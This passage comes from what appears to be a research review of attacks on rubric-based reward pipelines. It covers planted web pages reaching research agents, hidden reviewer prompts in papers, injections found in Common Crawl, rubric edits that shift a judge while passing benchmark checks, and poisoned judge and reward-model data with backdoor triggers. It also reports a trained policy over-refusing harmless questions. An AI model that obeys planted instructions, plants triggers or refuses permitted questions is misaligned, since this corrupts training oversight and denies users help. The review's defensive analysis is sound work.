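In the snippet test, the planted words made up about a third of the text an agent saw from that page. Zhang and colleagues also tested longer sources, which dilute the planted words, by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, with up to three altered pages per topic. Among runs where the altered text came up, the entity appeared in 52.5%, 40.6% and 29.7% of reports, in the order of the table. With three altered snippets instead of full threads, the figures were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. The rate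 was only 9 to 12 points lower with full threads, even though the planted text was less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved.

Some products were easier to promote than others. When the altered snippet came up, a made-up roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and a made-up cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. Each topic had only a few questions, so the individual percentages are rough. A rubric writer might likewise accept an unfamiliar shop more readily than an unfamiliar investment.

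Agents can also retrieve the same page for many questions. Each agent retrieved at least one editable page for several questions in at least 10 of the 11 topic groups, and one YouTube page came up for 11 questions comparing products. If a training set has many questions on one topic, a single altered page could shape several of its rubrics. Most training sets are more varied than these groups. In a test with a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the altered text came up in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

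*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack in which planted documents influence an agent's follow-up questions, so one document can affect the rest of the research. In a pipeline that writes new criteria from the policy's own searches, such an attack could influence which pages the rubric writer sees next.

These experiments tested reports rather than rubrics. A report can include a planted restaurant as one of five suggestions, but a rubric writer has to decide what any good answer needs and may reject a single brand as too narrow. A false fact doesn't look too narrow, but Zhang and colleagues measured promotion and did not test whether agents would state a false fact as a requirement.

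### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have already tried to influence automated grading by hiding instructions in their papers for any language model a reviewer might use. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identifies 18 such papers on arXiv and treats the count as a lower bound. The instructions were often in white or extremely small type, invisible to a person reading the page.

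In ten of the 18 papers, the hidden text was little more than a request for a positive review. Others included a request to recommend acceptance. At least one listed strengths for the model to praise and minor weaknesses to mention, which is close to a planted rubric because it specifies what the reviewer should look for as well as what to conclude.

The evidence on whether the instructions work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) retested one of the hidden prompts and found no clear effect. The model's review was already very positive without the prompt, so the prompt had little room to improve it, and the review still included the paper's faults despite the instruction to leave them out. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), hidden text did raise the scores that AI reviewers gave. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some models are still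 highly vulnerable and others are much more resistant.

Whether hidden text has any effect also depends on how software reads the file. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) took PDFs of simple arithmetic questions and added instructions to give a particular answer. GPT-4o, for example, followed an instruction in white text to mark a correct sum as false. When Guo and colleagues gave the models screenshots of two of the files instead, none detected the white text. A pipeline that extracts the text stored in a PDF can therefore pass on words that a person would not see, while one that works from images of the pages probably would not. The test used only four sets of questions, so it shows that the effect exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

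Several pipelines write rubrics from research papers, and a hidden message meant for a reviewer could reach their rubric writers by accident. A rubric writer might ignore the message because it isn't writing a review, or it might drop the criteria that penalise faults. None of the peer-review studies tested this, because they measured reviews and scores rather than rubrics.

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. It also describes an experiment in which papers written by AI agents, with no real experiments behind them, received favourable reviews. This matters for pipelines that treat papers as reliable sources, because a language model may accept a well-written paper whose results are false.

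### How common injections are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the Common Crawl web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, and excluded more than half as false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses. Searches of two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

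These numbers are a lower bound because the search could miss injections in other languages or with unusual wording, as well as pages that show different text to AI systems than to ordinary crawlers. The number of people involved is probably much smaller than the number of pages. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and nearly all of the 542 injections meant to make AI systems cite a particular source come from a single website.

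The table shows the injections' purposes. The numbers overlap because one injection can have several purposes. The last column is an inference about what could happen if a rubric writer obeyed the injection. Khodayari and colleagues did not test this.

| Purpose | Injections found | Possible effect on a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the output with random or useless text | 8,469 | An unusable rubric, which a basic format check would often catch |
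| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | A missing rubric, or one that ignores the page |
| Reveal automated visitors | 3,096 | An odd word or phrase in a criterion |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | Depends on the new task |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | A planted criterion |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | Probably none |

Only about one in ten of the injections had a purpose that fits a planted criterion. Many of the rest would damage a rubric in obvious ways.

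About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. A pipeline that keeps only the text of a page never receives them, but extracting the text also removes the signs that some of it was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of cases when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's full code. The smallest models were the most vulnerable, at 8% on plain text. This result is relevant to the design of *QuRL*, which, according to the unofficial summary, uses a small model to condense web pages for its rubric writer.

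These numbers make an accidental effect on training look unlikely. A random sample of 100,000 pages would contain fewer than one page with a known injection on average, and most models would probably ignore it. But training datasets aren't random samples, and someone who wanted to influence rubrics would choose pages that rubric writers are likely to retrieve. Among the pages with injections in October 2025 that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then, so a stored collection may keep such text for a long time.

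Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also searched Common Crawl. Injections in its malicious category, which covers data theft and destructive commands, increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be only a few pages. Most of the attempts were simple. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

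### Who has a motive

Marketers have the clearest motive, and the best evidence is about them. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence AI assistants. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software made these buttons easy to add. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services.

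Those prompts target an assistant's memory, not the source pages for rubrics. But people also put promotional content on pages that a rubric writer could read. Google found websites with injected instructions for AI systems to recommend a business, some of which seemed to have been written by an automated marketing tool. After an early version of the Cornell Tech study became public, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting there to influence AI answers, and the moderators changed their rules in response.

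A marketer could affect model training without knowing anything about it. A rubric writer and a consumer chatbot may use the same search results, so a page designed to get a product into chatbot answers could also lead to a planted criterion in the rubric. This follows from how the pipelines work, but none of the reports describes an actual case.

The evidence on state-linked publishing networks is thinner. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired article about chatbots passing on sanctioned Russian propaganda to their users as an example of manipulation outside the laboratory. A network that repeats a claim on many sites could also affect rubrics. A rubric writer that compares sources might mistake repetition for agreement, then add the claim as a required fact or use the network's position as the standard for a balanced answer. These effects on training are inferences, and the Wired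 example doesn't show that any state-linked network has tried to produce them.

People who object to AI companies using their work have left more visible traces. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, site operators had placed about 81% on their own pages. Many are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and others to spoil whatever a crawler collects. Google describes a site that sends AI visitors to a page of text that never finishes loading. Some of these site owners may be protesting against AI, while others may only want to reduce unwanted traffic or make a joke (one header is named "X-AI-Overlords"). The injections are evidence of resistance to data collection, but not of a campaign to change how developers reward their models.

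### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no experiment that traces the effect of a planted page through a rubric to a trained policy. Studies of research agents have measured how often planted text reaches a report, and studies of peer review have measured how it changes scores. Once a planted criterion is in a rubric, its effect on the reward can be calculated. The main unknown is how often a rubric writer turns a planted claim into a criterion.

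The available results don't show whether this would happen more or less often than a mention in a report. Some rubric writers are more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and some pipelines check their work. But a planted criterion may be easier to miss than a planted recommendation, because a user can see an unfamiliar company's name in a report, while a rubric may be one of thousands that nobody reads.

Researchers could measure this without publishing anything false by altering search results inside the test, as Zhang and colleagues did. They would write two sets of rubrics for the same questions, one from the original pages and one from the altered pages, and count how many planted claims became criteria. They would then train two copies of the same model, one with each set. Finally, they would ask both models new questions with web search turned off, because a model that could still find the altered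 pages might repeat them.

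## Rubric edits that pass validation and still shift a judge

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a judge's rubric so that the judge still did well on the benchmark a developer would check but gave worse verdicts on other questions. They then trained models on those verdicts. The altered text was in the rubric, not on a web page.

In this study, one rubric covers every question, whereas most of the pipelines above use a separate list for each. The judge picks the better of two answers to a question, so changing the rubric affects every comparison it makes, much as changing a line in a constitution does. The original helpfulness rubric came from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. Chen and colleagues class MT-Bench's grading as holistic, meaning that the judge gives one overall verdict, and they regard such rubrics as a forerunner of lists of separate criteria.

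### The two conditions for preference drift

Developers usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a trusted reference, such as human votes, on which of two answers is better. Guessing would give about 50% agreement. Developers measure agreement on a benchmark, then use the judge on a target domain where they have no reference labels, assuming it will do about as well.

Preference drift is a systematic shift in which answers a judge prefers. Ding and colleagues define the kind that rubric edits cause by two conditions. When a new rubric R′ replaces the original R, agreement has to fall on the target domain T and hold on the benchmark B:

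$$\mathrm{Agr}(R';T)<\mathrm{Agr}(R;T)-\tau$$

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R';B)\ge\mathrm{Agr}(R;B)-\varepsilon$$

Here τ is the smallest drop on the target that counts as drift, and ε is the largest drop on the benchmark that a developer would tolerate. The definition only requires τ to be positive, so a very small drop on the target could qualify. The size of that drop is therefore more informative than whether it meets the definition.

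A simple invented case shows how both conditions can hold at once. Suppose a judge agrees with the reference on 70% of pairs of every kind. A new rubric then makes it favour short answers. Agreement rises to 80% on pairs where the reference prefers the shorter answer and falls to 60% on pairs where the reference prefers the longer one. If q is the share of pairs on which the reference prefers the shorter answer, overall agreement changes by

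$$10\,(2q-1)\ \text{percentage points}$$

On a target domain with q = 0.2, agreement falls by 6 points. On a benchmark with q = 0.5, at least one verdict in ten also changes, but the gains and losses cancel, so average agreement stays the same.

### How the experiment worked

Ding and colleagues used five public datasets of paired answers with a recorded preference. For helpfulness, the benchmark was UltraFeedback and the targets were categories of questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. For harmlessness, they paired PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and RMB, a benchmark for reward models, in different combinations. The paper describes all five as human-preference datasets, but a language model labelled UltraFeedback, so the helpfulness tests compare a model's preferences on the benchmark with people's preferences on the targets.

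Each dataset provided 1,000 answer pairs for refining rubrics, 1,000 for choosing among them and 1,000 for the final measurement. The main judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. An automated search found the edits, using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the rubrics. Only the rubric's text changed, while the judge, questions and answers stayed the same. The edits could be extensive, since the search could rewrite the judge's entire prompt. The original helpfulness rubric is a single paragraph, while its replacements are a page long, with headings and a step-by-step procedure.

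For comparison, the experiment included four other ways of revising a rubric:

- Random rewriting produced new versions without any feedback on how they performed.
- Few-shot refinement gave the rewriting model a handful of example cases to learn from.
- TextGrad, an existing method for improving prompts, used written criticism of the judge's decisions.
- Benchmark-only refinement used the same search machinery without any target data.

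### How far agreement fell

The table shows Qwen3-14B's agreement with the reference under the original rubric and under the rubric the search found, for all seven pairings that Ding and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark agreement | Target agreement | Target change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | −27.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | −9.5 |
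| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | −7.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | −4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, problem solving | 72.8% → 73.0% | 61.5% → 57.6% | −3.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf | 69.5% → 70.3% | 67.3% → 64.1% | −3.2 |
| RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.7% → 85.6% | 69.0% → 67.4% | −1.6 |

In the largest case, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a small improvement, while on the target the judge's agreement with the reference fell from more than 80% of pairs to little better than guessing. This case is far from typical. The median loss across the seven pairings is 4.6 points, and swapping the benchmark and target of the largest case reduces the loss to 1.6 points. With 1,000 test pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 3 points, so the smallest losses could be partly chance.

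The rubric behind the 27.9-point loss also changed the standard substantially. The original rubric gave credit for steering a user towards safer alternatives, but the new one ranked a plain refusal of a harmful request above a refusal that explained the danger or suggested a legal alternative. Ding and colleagues describe the edits as natural and criterion-preserving, but this edit seems to change a criterion. Someone who read only the new rubric might find it sensible and would need to compare it with the original to see the change.

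Lower agreement also does not always mean worse judgement. The altered rubric for real-world questions favoured concise answers, so the judge agreed less with Arena's visitors when they had voted for the longer answer. Those visitors may themselves have been swayed by length.

### Other judges with the same rubric

The rubrics found with Qwen3-14B also lowered target agreement with judges that the search had never used. In the largest case, agreement fell by 21.7 points with Google's Gemma-3-27B and by 18.8 points with DeepSeek-V3. It fell in all eight combinations of the four main pairings and these two judges, by 2.1 to 21.7 points.

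A further test started the search from a smaller judge, Gemma-3-12B, and tried the resulting rubrics on three judges. Ding and colleagues call its harmlessness results weaker and more mixed, but that description depends on their having measured drift as the absolute gap between benchmark and target agreement. The gap shrinks when target agreement starts above benchmark agreement and falls towards it, even though the judge has become worse on the target. With Gemma-3-12B as the judge and RMB as the target, for instance, the gap narrowed from 10.2 to 5.5 points while target agreement dropped from 71.9% to 59.3%. By the paper's own definition of drift, target agreement fell in all 12 combinations of judge and pairing, by 1.1 to 21.0 points.

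This transfer makes it less useful to keep the choice of judge secret. Someone could develop a rubric on a freely available model and expect it to shift a different judge in the same direction, though the size of the shift would be hard to predict.

### From shifted verdicts to trained policies

To test whether the change would affect a trained model, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs from each domain, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They then trained models on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. For the harmlessness tests, they used models with most of their safety training removed, so that existing refusal habits would interfere less.

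Each trained model then wrote four answers to each of 1,000 new questions per domain. A reward model picked the best of the four, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the selected answers. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the table gives the share of comparisons that the policy trained under the altered rubric won against the one trained under the original. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means the two policies were equally good.

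| Training pairs | Test questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

These policies came from the pairings with losses of 9.5 and 7.1 points, not from the 27.9-point case. A 9.5-point loss means that at least 9.5% of the judge's verdicts changed, so a fairly modest change in the judge was enough to produce noticeably weaker models. When reward models scored the comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained under the altered rubric was generally no better than the model before training, and sometimes worse.

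Training on benchmark pairs alone also produced worse policies, even though the judge's agreement with the benchmark had held steady. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a benchmark's fixed answers and the new answers a trained model writes. Errors that cancel out could also explain it. As in the invented case above, a judge can shift many benchmark verdicts in one direction without changing its average agreement, and a policy trained on those verdicts learns to move in that direction.

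DeepSeek-V3 both rewrote the rubrics and compared the policies, so it was not an independent evaluator. Two reward models that were not used in the rewriting, one for helpfulness and one for safety, gave similar results, with the altered policy typically winning around 40% of comparisons on target questions. The experiment used preference labels on stored answers, and the judge never scored the policy's own answers during training. The setup is therefore more like pipelines that build preference datasets than those that use a rubric to compute the reward in every round.

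### Over-short answers and over-refusal

Two case studies illustrate the changed preferences. In the helpfulness case, a user asked which service to restart on a Linux laptop after suspending it several times, and requested a short answer. Under the original rubric, the judge chose a reply with several suggestions. Under the altered rubric, it chose a reply with a single command because the user had asked for brevity.

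The policy trained on such verdicts gave very short answers. When a user asked whether it knew about Project LIV, "yes or no", it replied only "Yes." The other policy said yes and added a description, which DeepSeek-V3 preferred. This example is weaker evidence than the numbers, because both the short laptop answer and the one-word reply did what the user had asked. Short answers become a fault when the policy also gives them to questions that need an explanation.

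The harmlessness case is clearer. A user had seen two people steal from a car and asked whether to report them. Under the original rubric, the judge preferred the answer that leaned towards reporting, since the other might discourage people from reporting crimes. Under the altered rubric, it preferred the non-committal answer, on the grounds that advice to report could be misused if the user was unsure of what had happened. The policy trained under the altered rubric later refused to say which physical characteristics people find attractive in a partner, while the other policy answered that tastes differ.

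Both shifts take a reasonable principle too far. Concise answers are often better, and withholding dangerous details is often safer. Neither shift uses a strange criterion that would stand out the way a brand name might.

### A language model preferred the altered rubrics

To check the quality of the altered rubrics, a language model compared each one with the original 30 times, with the order randomised. It chose the altered version every time. Ding and colleagues conclude that the drift did not come from badly written rubrics.

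The model's approval is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests, because it also preferred the randomly rewritten helpfulness rubrics in every run. It may have preferred any detailed, well-organised rubric to a one-paragraph original. The 30 runs also compared the same two texts, so they show that the model was consistent but add no new examples. The comparisons do show that a rubric can look better to a reviewing model and still work worse on the questions where a developer intends to use it.

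### Three defences

Ding and colleagues tested three countermeasures that need no labels from the target domain. In the largest case, most or all of the 27.9-point loss remained:

| Defence | Loss that remained, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding example comparisons that match the trusted reference | 25.3 |
| Taking a vote among several judges | 25.7 |
| Checking the rubric on a second benchmark | 27.9 |

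Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but here all the judges follow the same rubric, and the transfer results show that it pushes different models in the same direction. A second benchmark helps only if it contains enough of the comparisons on which the new rubric does badly. The rubric passes both benchmarks if its errors cancel out on the second as they do on the first.

Labels from the target domain would have been far more useful. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting the largest loss would take about 40 labelled target pairs per rubric. The 9.5-point loss would take about 420 and the 4.6-point loss about 1,800, which is a lot of human labelling for one rubric change.

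### Who could do this, and whether it happens by accident

In the experiment, the editor could replace the judge's whole rubric and had 2,000 labelled pairs from the target domain, while the developer was assumed to have none. An employee, a contractor or the supplier of a tool for improving prompts might have that access, but someone who writes a web page normally doesn't. A page can lead a rubric writer to add a planted criterion to the rubric for one question, but its author can't choose the wording of the whole rubric or test hundreds of versions against labelled answers. The 27.9-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of what a web author could achieve.

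The same shift might also happen without an attacker. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) presents the same finding, with the same maximum loss, as a failure of ordinary rubric refinement. In Ding and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-14B, random rewriting, few-shot refinement and TextGrad each lowered target agreement in all four main pairings. Random rewriting lowered it by 2.1 to 4.7 points, while the largest drop from few-shot refinement was from 82.6% to 58.7%.

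These comparisons don't show how often honest refinement goes wrong. Few-shot refinement and TextGrad used cases from the target domain. Random rewriting did not, but the choice of the final rubric did. From up to 30 testable candidates, Ding and colleagues selected the rubric with the lowest target agreement among those that passed the benchmark. Picking the worst of many candidates will usually lower target agreement, even if the average rewrite does no harm.

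The other two judges provide a fairer test because neither influenced that choice. For those judges, randomly rewritten rubrics lowered target agreement in five cases and raised it in three, while the rubrics from the search lowered it in all eight. Benchmark-only refinement, the closest match to what an honest developer would do, raised target agreement in the largest case from 82.6% to 85.0%. Accidental drift is plausible, particularly across many teams and revisions, but the largest losses appeared when the process was optimized to produce them.

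A limited search by title found no independent replication of these results and no published reply. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports the same finding under another title, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Shared rubric collections

Outsiders can supply finished rubrics through public collections, without having to influence a rubric writer through a web page. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, general chat and following instructions. Some of the science questions come from *ResearchQA* and from the set that Gunjal and colleagues built.

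Language models wrote the rubrics in three steps. They first drafted criteria from a question, a sample answer and a set of general principles. The process then merged drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. Finally, a model compared two very good answers and added harder criteria to separate excellent answers from good ones. The paper uses "rubric drift" for a different problem, in which criteria become generic or no longer relate to the task.

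An altered rubric in such a collection could affect training at two stages. Li, Zhao and colleagues first used rubrics to choose the best of several candidate answers, which gave them 30,000 examples for the model to imitate. They then used rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. After both stages, Qwen3-14B scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2, which gives other developers a good reason to use the collection.

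In another experiment, they trained the same base model on the same questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, using either the original rubrics or new ones they produced with their own process. Changing the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This was an honest attempt at improvement, but someone who substituted worse rubrics could lower the score in the same way.

Ding and colleagues' numbers don't apply directly to RubricHub, because it has a separate rubric for each question and its graders give a yes or no on each criterion. Its writing and medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria, so adding one of equal weight changes the raw score by only about 3%. But when answers in a group tie on everything else, comparing them with each other can magnify that difference.

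A broad shift would require the same kind of change in thousands of rubrics. That would be very difficult for a web author, but a collection's maintainer could do it with a short program, as could someone who took over the maintainer's account or published a modified copy. For example, they could raise the weight of every criterion about brevity without changing the wording. Merging drafts from several models doesn't protect against changes made after the merge.

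Developers who download a rubric collection are likely to judge it by the scores of the models they train on it, and preference drift can pass that kind of check. *RIFT* (2026), which classifies eight ways rubrics fail, makes the related point that training results alone don't reveal what is wrong with a rubric. Training on a collection could improve a model's HealthBench score and still make the model refuse harmless questions that HealthBench doesn't contain. No public test has measured whether a modified rubric collection can have this effect, and there is no evidence that anyone has tampered with RubricHub.

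## Poisoned data for training judges and reward models

Ding and colleagues changed only a rubric, not the judge. An attacker can also poison the examples used to train the judge, without changing any rubric. The fault is then in the judge's parameters, where reviewers can't read it, and it can distort scores under any rubric a developer supplies later.

This attack only works if someone trains the judge for grading. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as it came from OpenAI, so an attacker would have had to poison OpenAI's own training data. Reward models always need graded examples, and so do the small open judges that developers fine-tune (train further on a narrower task).

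### How an irrelevant feature earns a high score

A training example for a judge typically contains a question, an answer, a rubric, written feedback and a score. The judge learns to produce the feedback and the score from the first three. It can learn to rely on any property of the answers that helps predict the scores, even if that property is unrelated to quality.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person would prefer answer a to answer b:

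$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards for the two answers. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences recorded in the data more probable.

A simplified example shows how much it matters whether the attacker can change the recorded preference. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a bonus β, initially 0, if the answer ends by wishing the reader luck. In one pair, the better answer has quality 2 and the worse one has quality 0, so the model gives the better answer an 88% chance of being preferred.

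An attacker who controls only the text adds the good wishes to the better answer. The model already gives this preference an 88% chance, so training pushes β up with a strength of only 0.12, the remaining error. An attacker who also controls the label adds the wishes to the worse answer and marks it as preferred. The model had given that outcome a 12% chance, so the push is 0.88, about seven times as strong. β would have to reach 4, twice the quality difference between the two answers, for the model to give this false preference an 88% chance.

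Pairs in which neither answer contains the good wishes don't affect β, so unpoisoned data does little to correct the error if the feature is rare. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss the error, because few test answers have the feature. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and the feature that activates it a trigger.

### Control of the text only

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers with different levels of access to a judge's training data. The judge was Mistral-7B, an open model, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from a public dataset of answers scored from 1 to 5. The attacker also owned the model being judged and had trained it to put the trigger in every answer. The judge then scored that model's answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench.

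The table gives the average score before and after poisoning for three types of trigger, with up to 10% of the judge's training data altered.

| Attacker's control | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

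Tong and colleagues call the text-only setting web poisoning. It represents someone who posts text online hoping a developer will collect it, but who can't choose its score or ensure that it enters the training data. Tong and colleagues simulated this by adding the trigger to answers in the existing dataset that already had the top score, without using any web pages. They reasoned that a web author can write a very good answer and expect a high score for it.

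The paper's abstract reports a 20% inflation of the score, which matches the rise of about one point on the five-point scale with the rare word. The score fell slightly with the other two triggers. Even with the rare word, the judge gave the top score to only one of the 80 answers. This fits the simplified example, because the quality of a top-scored answer already explains its score.

A real web author would probably have less effect, because someone would have to collect the author's pages, turn them into scored examples and give them top marks. Matching the larger shares of poisoned data in the experiment would take thousands of such examples.

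The attacker's control over the judged model also matters, because in reinforcement learning the developer controls the policy. The policy would hardly ever write a particular rare word by chance, just as it would hardly ever mention a newly invented brand, so a rare-word trigger would add nothing to its reward. The policy would often write in a common style, but the style trigger didn't raise the score in the text-only setting.

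### Control of text and labels

An annotator who writes questions and grades the answers also controls the labels. In *BADJUDGE*, poisoning with this level of access raised the score for the style trigger from 2.38 to 4.62. This result is more worrying for training than the rare-word result, because a policy could come across the style by itself. But the poisoning also lowered the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 42.5% to 23.8%, damage that a developer could notice.

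Tong and colleagues measured only the judge's scores and did not train a policy on them. An earlier paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), studied that next step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a policy is trained with a reward model built from people's preferences. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by editing a public Anthropic dataset and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

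Altering 0.5% of the preferences reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Altering 4% reduced it to about 30%, so the model gave the more harmful answer the higher reward in most pairs. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed normal even with 10% of the data altered.

The trained chatbot was much harder to change. The attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data to backdoor it reliably, ten times as much as it took to mislead the reward model. Less was enough when training ran longer or when the attacker focused on a single topic, such as murder. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes its own answers and the annotator no longer grades them, so the policy has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. The attack also relies on the developer reusing the annotator's requests in this stage,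 because otherwise the policy would never see the trigger.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with direct preference optimisation, the method Ding and colleagues used. In its experiment, 10% of the training pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude to AI. Two models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but they expressed the attitude much less reliably when they wrote answers to new questions.

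### Votes from ordinary users

Users who vote on a chatbot's answers have less control than annotators, because the model writes the text they vote on. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could still teach a model something false. The user chooses prompts that sometimes get the model to produce a false claim, then votes for the responses that contain it.

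The researchers simulated these votes in a training set of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and used it to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement, the model chose a false claim about a fictional animal or object up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

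The effect was much weaker when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing from options. The false claims didn't carry over to written answers, even in training sets of up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of the answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard 10% poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than making it contradict what it has already learned.

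When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly, as someone with access to the training data could, 200 of them were enough for the model to state the false claim in 93% of open answers. The ordinary user did much worse, less because of the vote than because the training examples also contained the artificial prompts that had produced the claim. What the model learned from these examples carried over only partly to plain questions.

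The training method may matter too. Most of these results come from a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers. They describe this as comparable to the other results, but it is far smaller. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that the experiment couldn't include.

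### Control of the finished judge

Someone who publishes a judge for others to download can prepare its training data however they like. Tong and colleagues call this weight poisoning, although they didn't edit the weights (the model's parameters) directly. They let the attacker choose which examples to alter, then trained the judge as usual. The attacker could pick low-scoring answers and raise their scores to the maximum, so that only the trigger could explain the new scores.

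With the rare word, the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the judge gave 94% of the answers full marks. GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answers an average of about 1.6, so their quality had not improved. The attack was almost as strong on judges built from two other open models, Qwen and Llama 3, where scores rose to 4.8 and 4.7.

Altering 1% of the training data also had a large effect in this setting. The abstract describes a tripling of the score, and the results section gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6. The table in the appendix gives a rise from 2.0 to 4.5, which is closer to a doubling. Both sets of figures show a strong attack, but neither applies to someone who can only post text online.

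The attack was less reliable when the judge chose between two answers. With the rare word as the trigger, the attacker's model beat a rival model in 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%. With the style and sentence-structure triggers, its win rate fell, even when the attacker had full control.

Tong and colleagues also moved the trigger from the answer to the rubric, and the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.4. If a pipeline writes rubrics from web pages, this would make the judge easier to exploit, because the policy wouldn't have to produce the trigger. But a trigger in the rubric raises the score of every answer to that question, and group relative policy optimisation mostly cancels out a shared increase. The more likely harm is that good and bad answers would receive nearly the same score, so the policy would learn little from the question.

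Backdoored models could also affect a rubric before it is written. If a pipeline uses a model to rank search results, that model influences which pages the rubric writer sees. In another of their tests, altering 10% of the training passages for such a model made it rank the attacker's document first in 97% of searches.

### Averaging two judges

The best defence in *BADJUDGE* is model merging. A developer fine-tunes two judges from the same starting model and averages their parameters:

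$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=0.5\,\theta_A+0.5\,\theta_B$$

In the experiment, judge A gave scores and judge B chose between pairs of answers. Developers already merge such judges to get one model that can do both. Averaging the judges' weights halves the changes that fine-tuning made to each, and Tong and colleagues argue that this dilutes the backdoor. They had poisoned both judges, so the result doesn't depend on merging with a clean one.

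| Attacker's control | Score before poisoning | Poisoned judge | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
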